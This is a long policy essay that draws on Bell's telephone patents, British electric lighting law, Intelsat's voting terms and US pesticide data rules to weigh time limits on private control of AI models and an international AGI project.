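Bell also owned a network, and that ownership did not expire. It refused to connect its lines to those of the independents, so Bell's customers and theirs could not call each other. Mueller finds that from 1900 to 1915, at least 40% of the exchanges in cities of more than 5,000 people had a rival in the same city. People who wanted to reach everyone had to keep two telephones and pay two bills.

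The refusal did not defeat the independents straight away. Mueller even argues that it made competition stronger, because neither side's customers could call the other's. Each side had to sign up as many people and reach as many towns as it could, which lowered prices and spread the service. Gabel and Weiman broadly agree about the years before 1907.

But a telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, and a network with wider coverage can keep growing simply because newcomers join the one their contacts already use. By 1907 many businesses depended on the telephone, and they disliked paying for two services and wanted a single system.

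To build a national rival to AT&T, the independents needed long-distance lines between the largest cities. They built lines across whole regions, but in 1907 officials and courts in Boston, New York, Chicago and Milwaukee imposed conditions that delayed their entry. In 1909, AT&T bought the United States Telephone Company, which ran the largest group of independent exchanges in Ohio and Indiana and was leading the attempt to build the rival network. AT&T had cut its own long-distance rates until the company agreed to sell. Mueller thinks very long lines mattered less than Bell's ability to connect its customers to almost everyone within 100 miles.

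After Theodore Vail returned to run AT&T in 1907, the company became much more willing to connect with independents, but on terms that protected it. An independent that signed a "sublicence" got access to Bell's long-distance lines. In return, it had to stay within a small territory and could not connect to another long-distance company or build its own long-distance network. Edward Hall, who drafted the policy, recommended that neighbouring exchanges have separate contracts with different end dates, so that they could not easily leave together and form a rival network. He also wanted independents to raise their prices, because the public might learn from cheap service that low rates could be profitable.

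These contracts gave Bell far more control than its share of telephones suggests. By Gabel and Weiman's figures, Bell's own share rose only to 55% between 1907 and 1914, but the share including sublicensed companies rose from 63% to 85%. A sublicensed company still owned its telephones and collected its profits, but it no longer decided which long-distance network its customers could use.

Historians disagree about how much of this Bell achieved by unfair means. Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, calls AT&T's response to the new companies predatory and argues that government regulation and imperfect capital markets made it effective. Mueller puts more weight on customers' wish to reach everyone through one system. Neither account of Bell's recovery depends on the two expired patents. Before 1913, newer patents also seem to have mattered less than lines, contracts and purchases,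 although Bell later used such patents against competitors as well.

The independents asked the government for help, and in 1913 AT&T settled an antitrust case with the Kingsbury Commitment. It agreed to sell its controlling interest in Western Union, which had promised in 1879 to stay out of telephones, and to let independents use its long-distance lines if they did not compete with it. A town with two rival networks therefore gained little from the settlement. In 1921 Congress allowed AT&T to buy competing telephone companies under a regulator's supervision.

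Wisconsin went further with a 1911 law that let its Railroad Commission order rival networks to connect, which the commission did in La Crosse and Janesville. Bell's local company fought the order up to the state's supreme court. It argued that its La Crosse customers would leave once they could make long-distance calls from either network, and many did. Its share of subscribers there fell from 25% in 1913, when the commission first ruled, to 9% in 1918, when it sold its business to the independent company. Bell did not suffer similar losses in Janesville.

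The La Crosse result is hard to interpret because Bell's share of customers had already been falling from 38% in 1910. The decline still suggests that some customers would have left Bell sooner without its exclusive access to long-distance lines. But the order did not preserve competition in La Crosse, which ended up with a single telephone company.

### Free patents, but no customers

By 1956 Bell owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its local operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. It also held thousands of patents, many from Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. A government investigation in 1934 had found that Bell was using fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

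The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against a breakup. In January 1956 the case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and its future patents for a reasonable fee. It kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

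The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force, with an average of seven and a half years left to run. For most other companies, the decree was much like an early expiry, so it allows an unusually direct test of how expiry affects later inventors. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) carried out that test in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*.

They counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, since inventors have to cite the patents they build on. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents held by others. Each match came from the same year and technical field as the Bell patent and had received the same number of citations up to 1949. The two groups received citations at almost the same rate until 1954, the year Bell proposed compulsory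 licensing to settle the case. In 1955, Bell's patents began to receive more citations than the matched patents. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample would have expired anyway.

Free licensing increased other companies' citations of Bell's patents by 17%, from about 0.115 to 0.135 per patent per year, or nearly 1,000 extra citations across all the patents in the decree. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. They cited the patents 32% more, while everyone else cited them 6% more. Bell had previously charged royalties of only 1 to 6% of sales, so small inventors may have found it harder to get Bell to negotiate than to pay its royalties.

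The decree excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse because they already had licensing agreements with Bell, and their citations of Bell's patents did not increase. Their citations should have increased too if the patents had just happened to become more useful in 1955.

Almost all of the extra innovation came from outside telecommunications, in fields such as audio equipment and measuring instruments. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the lawsuit with helping the independent semiconductor industry get started. But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telephone equipment, the business the lawsuit was about, although 42% of Bell's patents were most likely to be used there. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the journal version.

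Their explanation is that a manufacturer could now use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost nobody to sell the telephones to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. Bell's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing, which suggests that the cause was not a lack of good ideas in telephone research.

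The decree is better evidence about the benefits of early expiry than about its costs. Bell had already made the inventions it had to give away, and it could still charge for new ones. It was also a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. Its research spending kept pace with its revenue. An AI developer without that protection might invest less if it expected a similar order every few years.

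In 1984, after another antitrust case, the government separated the local operating companies from the rest of Bell. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19% compared with similar fields. The share of equipment that the operating companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but Bell produced as many top inventions as before. The 19% is a rise in new patents and the 17% is based on citations to old ones, so comparing them does not show which remedy had the larger effect. The results do suggest that inventors of telephone equipment needed access to customers more than they needed free patents.

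After the telephone patents expired, Bell faced real competition for over a decade, then regained much of its power through its control of the network. A developer whose exclusive rights in a model expired might likewise keep control through its computing capacity or the software its customers already use. Courts in the later AT&T litigation developed a test for when an owner must share a facility that rivals need, but a time limit on patents or secrets would not itself require owners to share such facilities.

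AI users are under less pressure than telephone users were to all choose the same company, because people who use different companies' models can still write to each other. That pressure could grow if one company's AI agents worked much better with each other than with outsiders. A time limit on private control is also harder to apply to AI, because developers keep their model weights secret, whereas Bell's patents had already made his invention public.

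## British electric lighting, 1882 to 1888: a time limit set at the start

In 1882, when very few electricity networks existed, the British Parliament set a time limit on private control of the networks, not just on patents. Under the Electric Lighting Act, a private company could obtain the right to lay cables in the streets and sell electricity, but after 21 years the local authority could buy it out.

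This case resembles that of AI because Parliament limited private control of a general-purpose technology before society depended on it. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had demonstrated electric lamps suitable for ordinary rooms only a few years earlier, and towns already had gas. Ministers acted early because earlier Parliaments had given gas and water companies open-ended rights and regretted it. In parliamentary debates recorded in Hansard, Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge, wanted to avoid another monopoly that the public could buy back only at "a ruinous price". Even Lord Salisbury, who thought the 1882 terms too harsh, said as prime minister in 1888 that the country might never get free of its promises to the water companies, according to Hansard.

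### The right to buy

Section 27 of the Act, which *The State and Electrical Distribution* (Gordon, 1891) reproduces in full, set the terms of purchase. Gordon worked in electricity supply and wrote for a book against socialism, so he was a hostile source, but the section's wording is clear. Once 21 years had passed since Parliament confirmed a company's "provisional order" (its permission to supply an area), the local authority had six months to require a sale. If it did not, the company carried on, and the authority got another chance every seven years.

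The price was the market value of the land, buildings and equipment at the time of purchase, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute. The company would get nothing for goodwill, profits or being forced to sell. Suppose these assets were worth £100,000 and the company earned £15,000 a year. An investor content with a 5% return would pay £300,000 for the business, but the local authority would pay only £100,000.

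The price in a sunset clause therefore determines how much income the owner loses along with control. If the authority paid £300,000, the shareholders would no longer run the company but would keep the value of its future profits. If it paid £100,000, they would also lose two-thirds of that value. The authority could decline to buy a failing business.

Parliament had a precedent in the *Tramways Act 1870*, which also let local authorities buy tramways after 21 years at a price that excluded past and future profits. Gordon thought the comparison unfair because a tram company had a monopoly on its route and could expect passengers from the first day, whereas an electricity company had to persuade people to rewire their houses for a light that cost more than gas.

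### From seven years to 42

The Bill of April 1882 proposed a term of seven years. The companies' lawyers asked for 21, and a Commons committee chose 15. (Lord Rayleigh later remembered the committee's figure as 14, but the debates of 1882 and Gordon both give 15.) Chamberlain said the committee's duty was to accept the shortest term that left room for the technology to develop. In the Lords, the minister presenting the Bill pointed out that 15 years was a year longer than a patent then lasted, according to Hansard.

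These terms were guesses. One MP complained that the experts could not agree on what electric light cost. By August, Chamberlain had changed his mind and accepted the Lords' figure of 21 years, because companies now expected to spend hundreds of thousands of pounds on a single installation. He was in effect estimating how long they would need to recover their investment. Hansard records that he also secured a provision allowing a company and local authority to agree on a shorter term.

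The government promised to change the terms if they discouraged investment. Salisbury warned that getting any new law through Parliament was difficult. Peers introduced three amending Bills in 1886, but Parliament did not change the law until August 1888. The new Act extended the term to 42 years, with a chance to buy every ten years after that.

The 1888 Act improved the purchase price only slightly. The Bill had included payment for goodwill, but its sponsor believed the Commons would reject it for that reason, and the companies agreed to give up the payment in return for the longer term. Hansard shows that the Lords instead valued the equipment as installed and ready for immediate work, rather than as "old iron". Some later accounts call this the price of a going concern, but that overstates it, because the price of a going concern also includes the value of its customers and expected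 profits.

### Did the time limit stop investment?

By February 1888 the Board of Trade had granted 59 provisional orders and five short-term licences to companies, and 15 orders and two licences to local authorities. According to Hansard, the Board's president told the Commons that it knew of no case in which these powers were being used. Lord Thurlow, who sponsored the 1888 Bill, blamed the "crushing effect" of the 1882 Act. He contrasted Britain with the United States, where he counted 120 electric light companies paying dividends of 6 to 14%. Gordon agreed that Parliament had prevented a possible future harm by making any present benefit impossible.

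The main rival explanation is a stock-market crash. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) finds that 39 British electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash in 1882, far more than the industry raised in any other country at this stage. Nearly half went to Anglo-American Brush, which owned the rights to a system of powerful arc lamps, and to the regional companies that had bought licences from it. In August 1882, the month the Act passed, Brush's directors paid out the licence money as a special dividend to shareholders and bonuses to themselves. In December they demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The shares collapsed, and by the end of 1885 all but one of the licensed companies had gone into liquidation, returning less than a tenth of the cash shareholders had put in.

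The Act and the crash came within months of each other, so a fall in investment after 1882 does not by itself show which was responsible. Kennedy and Delargy's figures allow a better test because they separate electricity suppliers from equipment makers, and the purchase clause applied only to suppliers.

| Money raised by recently launched companies | Electricity suppliers | Equipment makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
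| 1882 | £1,190,000 | £967,000 |
| 1883 | £50,000 | £34,000 |
| 1884 | £1,000 | £45,000 |
| 1885 | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| 1886 | £60,000 | £6,000 |
| 1887 | £561,000 | £28,000 |
| 1888 | £434,000 | £311,000 |

The first row covers companies launched from 1880 to 1882, and the other rows cover later ones. Equipment makers and suppliers both lost over 95% of their funding in 1883. The crash explains this better than the Act does, because equipment makers did not face a forced sale. The Act could still have hurt them indirectly, since they would have had more customers if more suppliers had been in business. Investors still had money in 1884, when a sound equipment company formed by the merger of Edison's and Swan's British businesses easily raised £44,600.

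The crash probably caused most of the collapse, but the Act helps to explain why suppliers took until 1887 to recover. Money returned to suppliers that year but hardly at all to equipment makers. The Lords had passed a Bill for a 42-year term in that year's session, and Kennedy and Delargy report that many of the new suppliers had been waiting for the law to change.

An earlier study of share prices, Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future?* (2020), found that regulation had an "imperceptible" effect on the industry's stock-market launch in 1882. Shares were still expensive in June and July, after the committee had settled on 15 years. But one MP remarked at the time that people were buying in the hope of reselling at a gigantic profit, and buyers who planned to resell soon had little reason to care what would happen in 15 years.

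### The companies that went ahead anyway

Kennedy and Delargy accept that the Act inhibited investment, but stress the exceptions. In 1882 the engineer Robert Hammond demonstrated lighting in Hastings, Eastbourne and Brighton, and leading citizens formed companies to buy his installations and sell electricity without asking for official permission. In January 1883 the engineers Arthur Holmes and John Clough Vaudrey founded a company in Liverpool with a nominal capital of £10,000. They ran cables over the roofs from their generator to hotels, theatres and houses, and because they did not dig up the streets, they did not need an order under the Act.

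These companies show that it was possible to sell electricity in Britain in the 1880s, but they had avoided the time limit, so they are not evidence that investors were willing to accept it. The Liverpool company also stayed small at first. It raised another £10,000 in 1887, then over £230,000 from 1889 to 1894, after the law had changed and it had permission to lay cables under the streets.

Parliament could impose a time limit on electricity companies because they wanted its permission to dig. An AI developer needs no similar permission to train a model or sell access to it. If a government attached a time limit to an optional benefit, such as public land for data centres, developers that could do without the benefit would avoid the limit.

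Kennedy and Delargy also argue that the fear of compulsory purchase was "badly misguided". Of the 17 companies they list as sold to local authorities before 1914, three had failed. The other 14 generally did well, and the average return they calculate is 11.1% a year. Only one sale, in Winchester, was compulsory, and investors there still earned 5.6%. But all these sales took place after Parliament relaxed the law, and nearly all were by agreement. An investor in 1883 had no right to such generous treatment and could not have known it would come.

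### How far ahead investors looked

The historian Leslie Hannah thought 21 years was beyond most investors' horizon. If so, the length of the term should hardly have mattered. This is more plausible if investors' discount rate, r, was high. Under the discounting used for recovery periods, if a company earns the same income every year forever, the share of its present value that comes after T years is e^(−rT).

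| Term | Where it appeared | Value after the term, at 5% | Value after the term, at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 years | First Bill, 1882 | 70% | 50% |
| 15 years | Commons, 1882 | 47% | 22% |
| 21 years | Act of 1882 | 35% | 12% |
| 42 years | Act of 1888 | 12% | 1.5% |

Hannah's view is reasonable for investors who discounted the future at 10%, since they would have lost only an eighth of the value. At 5% they would have lost over a third, which is hard to ignore. One MP who opposed the 15-year term reckoned that shareholders would have to make 10% a year throughout it to get their money back. If he assumed the equipment would be worthless at the end, that is a return of about 5.5%, so some people may well have had the lower rate in mind.

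The table probably understates the loss in one respect, because Gordon expected a new company to earn nothing for two years and very little for another two or three. If a steady income began only after five years, the share after year 21 would be 45% at a 5% discount rate and 20% at 10%. But the company would get something for its equipment when it sold.

Lord Rayleigh, the physicist, thought Parliament was focused too much on the number of years. He told the Lords in 1886, when introducing one of the amending Bills, that even a short term might not have been an obstacle if the price had been reasonable. He complained, according to Hansard, that investors would bear the whole loss if an enterprise failed but would have to sell it for far too little if it succeeded. A low purchase price takes value only from enterprises that succeed, so it does the most damage to risky projects.

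According to Hansard, when the government offered a term of 30 years, or 42 with the local authority's consent, Rayleigh replied that a longer term would not be enough without a better price. The Act of 1888 came close to testing this, because it doubled the term from 21 years to 42 and barely changed the price. Suppliers raised a great deal of money around the time it passed. Rayleigh seems to have been right about 21 years but too pessimistic about 42. Even for investors who used a 5% discount rate, only about an eighth of the value depended on a final price paid after 42 years. Thurlow had made the same point, saying that a longer term would make the terms of purchase less important.

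A low price also costs customers money. Lord Herschell, a lawyer and former minister, warned that companies expecting to lose value at the end would charge more in the meantime, so one generation would pay extra for the next generation's cheap light. If its savings earned 5%, a company that expected to get nothing for its equipment would have to set aside 2.8% of its capital every year to recover the money over 21 years, but only 0.7% a year over 42 years.

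### The last years of a term

A longer term does less to answer Rayleigh's second argument. He expected an electricity company to start small and expand, so it would need to raise money repeatedly. Late in the term, nobody would want to provide that money. The company would also hesitate to improve its equipment or serve new streets, and customers would suffer.

By the same calculation, at a 5% discount rate, someone who invests at the start of a 21-year term gets 65% of the value of a permanent income, while someone who invests in year 16, with five years left, gets only 22%. The figure is also 22% in year 37 of a 42-year term, so Parliament had only postponed the problem. Even Thurlow, who supported the 42-year term, feared that companies might "scamp" their work towards the end if the price was not fair.

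Section 27 provided payment for new machinery, but only at second-hand prices. One peer claimed that a machine lost half its value after three weeks' use. Gordon quotes an article in *The Times* that said a company might also get nothing for an old but still profitable machine it had replaced.

An AI developer would have an even stronger reason to stop investing if the price covered only its equipment. Chips can be sold second-hand, but a legislature would have to decide whether to pay for training runs, research and weights. If the developer's control over all its models ended in 2040, it would have little reason to begin an expensive training run in 2039. Giving each new model its own full term, as patents do for inventions, would avoid this, but the company would then always control its newest model.

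One remedy is to pay for recent investment. If a company spends £1 million on equipment that will last ten years and has to sell it after three, its successor could pay £700,000 for the seven years of use that remain. This would protect late investment without paying for a monopoly's future profits. But the company might spend carelessly if someone else would cover part of the bill, so an outsider would have to check that the spending was sensible. For AI, the payments might be modest for models, which lose much of their value when a better one appears, but much larger for data centres.

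Members of Parliament suggested several other remedies in the 1880s:

- **A limited payment for goodwill.** The MP J. K. Cross proposed paying up to 25% more than the value of the equipment.
- **More time for unprofitable companies.** Another MP wanted companies that had not made enough money to be able to apply for another seven or 14 years, as patent holders sometimes could. This would help unlucky investors, but it would also reward a company for looking unprofitable.
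- **A price based on the stock market.** One peer pointed to railways in India, which the government could buy at their average share price over the previous seven years.
- **Limits on profits instead of a purchase.** Rayleigh's own Bill would have removed the compulsory sale. Companies could have paid higher dividends only if they cut their prices, as gas companies did.

Liverpool offers some evidence that a full price can keep investment going. In 1889 the Board of Trade insisted that the city should be able to buy the company as a going concern after 21 years, and the two sides later agreed on 1900 as the earliest date. The company kept issuing shares until 1894. The city grew impatient and bought it by agreement in 1896 for £405,000, almost exactly its stock market value. This is only one company, and it stopped raising money six years before the city could have forced a sale, so it does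 not show whether a full price would keep investment going in the last years before that date.

In 1882, Parliament rejected paying the full market price for a company because that price can include the profits from overcharging customers who have nowhere else to go. A successor that pays it may have to keep overcharging to recover its money, so people who depend on the service might notice little difference after control changes hands.

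### When the successor has a rival business

Parliament also had to choose who could take over from the companies, and its choice of local authorities may have done more harm than the length of the term. Kennedy and Delargy argue that the fundamental obstacle was the assumption that local authorities would shape electricity supply. They were reluctant to risk ratepayers' money on a technology they did not understand, yet they could obstruct private companies that were willing to try. Even Liverpool, which bought a flourishing company, kept its network within the city's boundaries and missed the savings of a larger one.

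Some local authorities also owned the gasworks. The 1888 Act made this conflict of interest worse by normally requiring their consent before a company could get an order. Gordon describes a company that canvassed Barrow-in-Furness and found enough demand to invest there. The town's council, which sold gas, objected that there was no demand, and the Board of Trade refused the order. Gordon says the Board granted no order that session without the local authority's written consent.

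Public ownership could work well for a well-understood technology. The MP for Leeds told the Commons that the price of gas had fallen from at least 4s. 6d. per 1,000 cubic feet, when the city bought its gas companies, to 1s. 10d. This supported letting a city take over a mature business, but it didn't justify letting a city keep a new one out.

The Board of Trade took more care over the purchase dates in London, where many companies and local authorities were involved. According to Hansard, in 1895 it was trying to make the right to buy begin on the same date across the whole city, as far as possible. Unlike Bell's staggered contracts, a common date would make it easier for London to combine its networks under one successor.

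## Intelsat: an early leader agrees to give up its majority

In 1964, the United States was well ahead of its allies in communications satellites. It negotiated a time limit with its partners, whereas Parliament had imposed one on the British electricity companies. A private American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), got 61% of the votes in Intelsat, the international body that would own the first global satellite system. In return, the US promised that the members would renegotiate the arrangement within about five years. The agreement that followed took away Comsat's majority and later its job of running the system.

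### A private company with a public job

Congress created Comsat in 1962, partly to stop AT&T from building a satellite system first. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), AT&T had told the US regulator in 1960 that it planned to build one, which would probably have served only rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach developing countries and win them over from the Soviet Union. In June 1964, Comsat sold 10 million shares at $20 each, half to the public and half to communications companies, according to its anniversary booklet (Comsat, 1978). Shareholders elected 12 of the directors and the US president appointed the other three.

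Abbott Washburn, who later led the American negotiators, recalls in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that several senators filibustered the 1962 Act. They argued that the US had developed the technology and should keep it, leasing circuits to everyone else. But Comsat had a weaker claim to have earned control than today's AI developers do, because the US government had done much of the early research and owned all the rockets.

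### Sixty-one votes out of a hundred

Under the interim agreements, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member paid a fixed percentage of the system's cost, at first estimated at $200 million, and had the same percentage of the votes. Comsat had 61.0% and Britain came next with 8.4%. The negotiators based these shares on expected telephone traffic. They included long domestic calls, such as those between the US mainland and Hawaii or Puerto Rico, which raised the American share.

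New members could take up to 17% of the votes between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Comsat could therefore never fall below 83% of its original 61.0%, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1%, but with that figure Comsat could have lost its majority.)

Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone, as long as enough other members attended. On 14 important subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets and prices, a decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, so Comsat needed 12.5 votes from others. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain decisions needed to get the first satellites working, 8.5 extra votes were enough, so Comsat could win with only those three countries. The other members could never pass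 an important decision over Comsat's objection, because they had only 39 votes.

As manager, Comsat also selected most contractors and ran the satellites, but a committee of the members set policy and had to approve any contract over $500,000.

The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969. The US then had three months to call a conference, and the members would try to have a new agreement in force by January 1, 1970. Any new agreement had to protect the members' investments and give all of them a chance to help set general policy.

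This was a duty to renegotiate, which is weaker than a sunset clause. The interim agreement would remain in force until another replaced it, so Comsat would keep its majority if the talks failed. The committee could also recommend making the interim agreement permanent.

### Why the leader made the promise

In February 1964, American officials prepared for a meeting with European governments in Rome. Their position paper, included in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, predicted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It also predicted that the Europeans would want assurances about the final organisation, possibly as a condition for letting Comsat manage the interim system.

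The Americans and Europeans struck roughly that bargain. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans preferred to settle the permanent terms later. The Americans cared most about the type of satellite, which had to be decided early. They wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because these work with simpler ground stations that poor countries could afford. Once the system was committed to that design, later votes mattered less to the Americans.

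The US also could not do without other countries' cooperation, because foreign governments controlled the other end of every international call. Most of the organisations that signed for other countries were post offices or state telephone agencies. They could decline to build a ground station, or send their calls through undersea cables, which were due to expand greatly by 1966. The system also needed radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body where each country had one vote.

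A rival European system would have been an even stronger threat, but not a credible one. The State Department thought Europe was several years from launching any communications satellite on its own rockets, and many years from a competitive system. European governments considered threatening to build one anyway, then realised they couldn't.

Comsat wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, but the Europeans replied in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common". The State Department's legal adviser suspected that Comsat would have to accept this. The Europeans could also refuse to join. When Comsat and the Pentagon discussed sharing the satellites, European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system that set aside half its capacity for the American military. Many people in Washington also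 opposed sharing, and the armed forces eventually built separate systems for their classified communications.

### How the majority ended

The conference opened in February 1969. The first head of the American delegation thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months. Two-thirds of the members had signed the new agreement by December 1972, and it took effect on February 12, 1973. The delay let Comsat keep its majority for eight and a half years instead of the planned five and a half.

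| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comsat's votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Could Comsat block an important decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until February 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

Under the voting rule printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), the board could make an important decision in two ways. The decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, Comsat could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to help block the second.

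The 40% cap applied to votes, not money. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each member's financial stake matched its share of the system's use, and it received a return on the capital it put in. If Comsat accounted for half the use, it would hold half the investment and earn the return on it, but would have only 40% of the votes. The other governors would divide the excess 10% equally.

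Washburn gives reasons why Comsat went along with this. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and more countries kept building ground stations. American use was rising, but more slowly than everyone else's combined, so Comsat's share would shrink anyway. Its managers saw the change as inevitable and focused on getting workable terms. Washburn was describing his own success 14 years later, so he may have made the talks sound smoother than they were. But he admits that Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

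Comsat also didn't have the final say. It had several representatives on the American delegation, but disputes the delegation couldn't settle went to the State Department and once to the White House. A private company negotiating for itself might have kept the talks going much longer, since the interim agreement had no expiry date.

The US was able to give up votes partly because it kept control of its rockets. Intelsat's contractors generally had to share inventions from their contract work with all members for use in the joint system, but launch technology was exempt. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. In a January 1971 letter published by the State Department, an American official explained that the US would guarantee launches for regional systems if Intelsat did not object, but could not promise in advance to launch them if it did. The US therefore kept leverage over potential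 rivals for years after Comsat lost its majority, much as Bell did with its long-distance lines after its patents expired.

### Intelsat as a model for AGI

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, use this history to suggest how governments could build AGI together. They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. People who write about an international AGI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful additional comparison because AGI, like satellite communication, would be mainly commercial but also strategically important.

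They draw three practical lessons from Intelsat: weighted voting can leave the US in charge while giving its allies real influence, a small group can agree faster than the whole world, and interim terms can postpone the hardest disagreements. It took only two years to get from an American law to a signed international agreement. They consider Intelsat a promising model for an international AGI project if there is going to be one, but they don't claim that such a project would be a good idea.

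They concede four differences:

- **The benefits of AGI could be far larger.** They think this makes agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. It also makes it more important to share with countries outside the project.
- **AGI would matter more to the military.** The US might refuse to share it, so they suggest limiting full membership to a few close allies.
- **Governments have been less involved in AI than they were in satellites.** A joint project could therefore be harder to set up and run.
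- **The US depends on its allies more.** Taiwan's TSMC and the Netherlands' ASML provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace. This gives allies more to bargain with, though it could also slow the talks.

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) turned the comparison into a concrete proposal. He described it as work in progress that he did not plan to pursue further. The full text, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, favours a project that has a monopoly on AGI development, includes safeguards that make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship, and tries to avoid locking in major decisions.

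That last aim is hard to combine with the 1964 bargain. The US accepted less influence later because it could make the most important decision first. For satellites, that decision was about orbits and ground stations, and other countries could accept it. The early decisions about AGI might include whose instructions it follows and who can change them. A leader that made those decisions while it held a majority could give up the majority on schedule and lose very little.

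### Would an AI leader need partners?

An AI developer does not need foreign governments' help to serve customers abroad, who can use a model over the internet without a local telephone agency or ground station. A foreign government can ban the service, but the ban would mainly hurt its own people. By contrast, a government that refused to connect to Intelsat also hurt Americans who wanted to call its country.

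Allies have more power over the supply of chips than they had over satellite technology in 1964, when the US did not depend on any ally for it. Without TSMC and ASML, American developers would struggle to get new advanced chips. But MacAskill and Hadshar note that this could change if the US built its own chip industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI. An ally can refuse to supply more chips but can't easily take back the ones already in American data centres.

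In 1964, the Europeans could accept a promise to renegotiate later because they expected to be stronger by then. Suppose that in 2027 Taiwan and the Netherlands agree to supply a project in which the US has 60% of the votes, and the US promises to renegotiate in 2032. If the project's own AI has helped to build chip factories in Arizona by then, the allies will have little left to withhold. They would do better to insist at the start that the American share of the votes fall automatically on a set date, and to keep some means of enforcing this.

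MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the US may be less willing to make this kind of trade if it expects its lead to grow. One question in a later Forethought series is whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. If it could, no partner would have much leverage over it. For now, the leading developers are less secure because customers abroad can switch to open-weight models. European governments had no comparable alternative to American satellites.

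Congress created Comsat to build a system with other countries, and people who bought its shares could read that in the law. The US government could then bargain with Comsat's votes. It has no such power over the votes or models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It would first have to legislate, buy that power or persuade the companies to agree, and it would have to deal with several companies instead of one.

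### Back to private owners

The permanent agreement did not settle control of the satellites for good either. During the talks, the US had wanted a single global system, while European countries wanted the right to build regional ones. They compromised on a rule that a country planning a separate system had to consult Intelsat, but Intelsat's findings would only be recommendations. American companies applied to compete with Intelsat in 1983, and President Reagan permitted it the following year. Washburn complained that the US could now ignore the objections of nearly every other country without penalty.

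Fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's telephone business. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and prices fell in poor countries too because it had to charge everyone the same rates. After the Cold War, the US had less reason to support a system designed to win those countries over. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, 28 years after its members ended one private company's majority. If a group of governments takes control of an AI system, the agreement should specify whether they can sell it, and to whom.

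## Secrets shared after a set period: pesticide data and model weights

US pesticide law limits how long a company has exclusive use of data that it has kept secret. That makes it a closer precedent for a time limit on AI than the handover of electricity cables or satellite votes, which are easy to transfer on a set date because everyone knows where they are. Much of what an AI developer controls is information that nobody outside the company has seen, and secrets such as model weights, unlike patents, have no set term.

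### Ten years of exclusive use

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. The tests are expensive. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the data it submitted, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A rival that wants to sell a product with the same active ingredient could repeat the tests, or the EPA could rely on the ones it already has without showing them to the rival.

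Since 1978, the data supporting a new active ingredient have gone through three stages, which the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* sets out:

1. For ten years after the EPA first registers the pesticide, it may not rely on the data for a rival's application unless the company that submitted them agrees.
2. From then until 15 years after the company submitted the data, the EPA may rely on them without permission, provided the rival has offered to pay.
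3. After that, rivals can rely on the data for free.

The exclusive period starts when the EPA registers the pesticide, and the payment period starts when the company submits its data. (The Supreme Court's opinion counts the ten exclusive years from submission, but the statute, as GovInfo prints it, counts them from registration.) If a company submits its data in 2030 and the EPA registers the pesticide in 2032, rivals need permission to use the data until 2042 and have to offer payment until 2045. A slow review therefore doesn't shorten the exclusive period, though it can use up part of a patent term that runs from filing.

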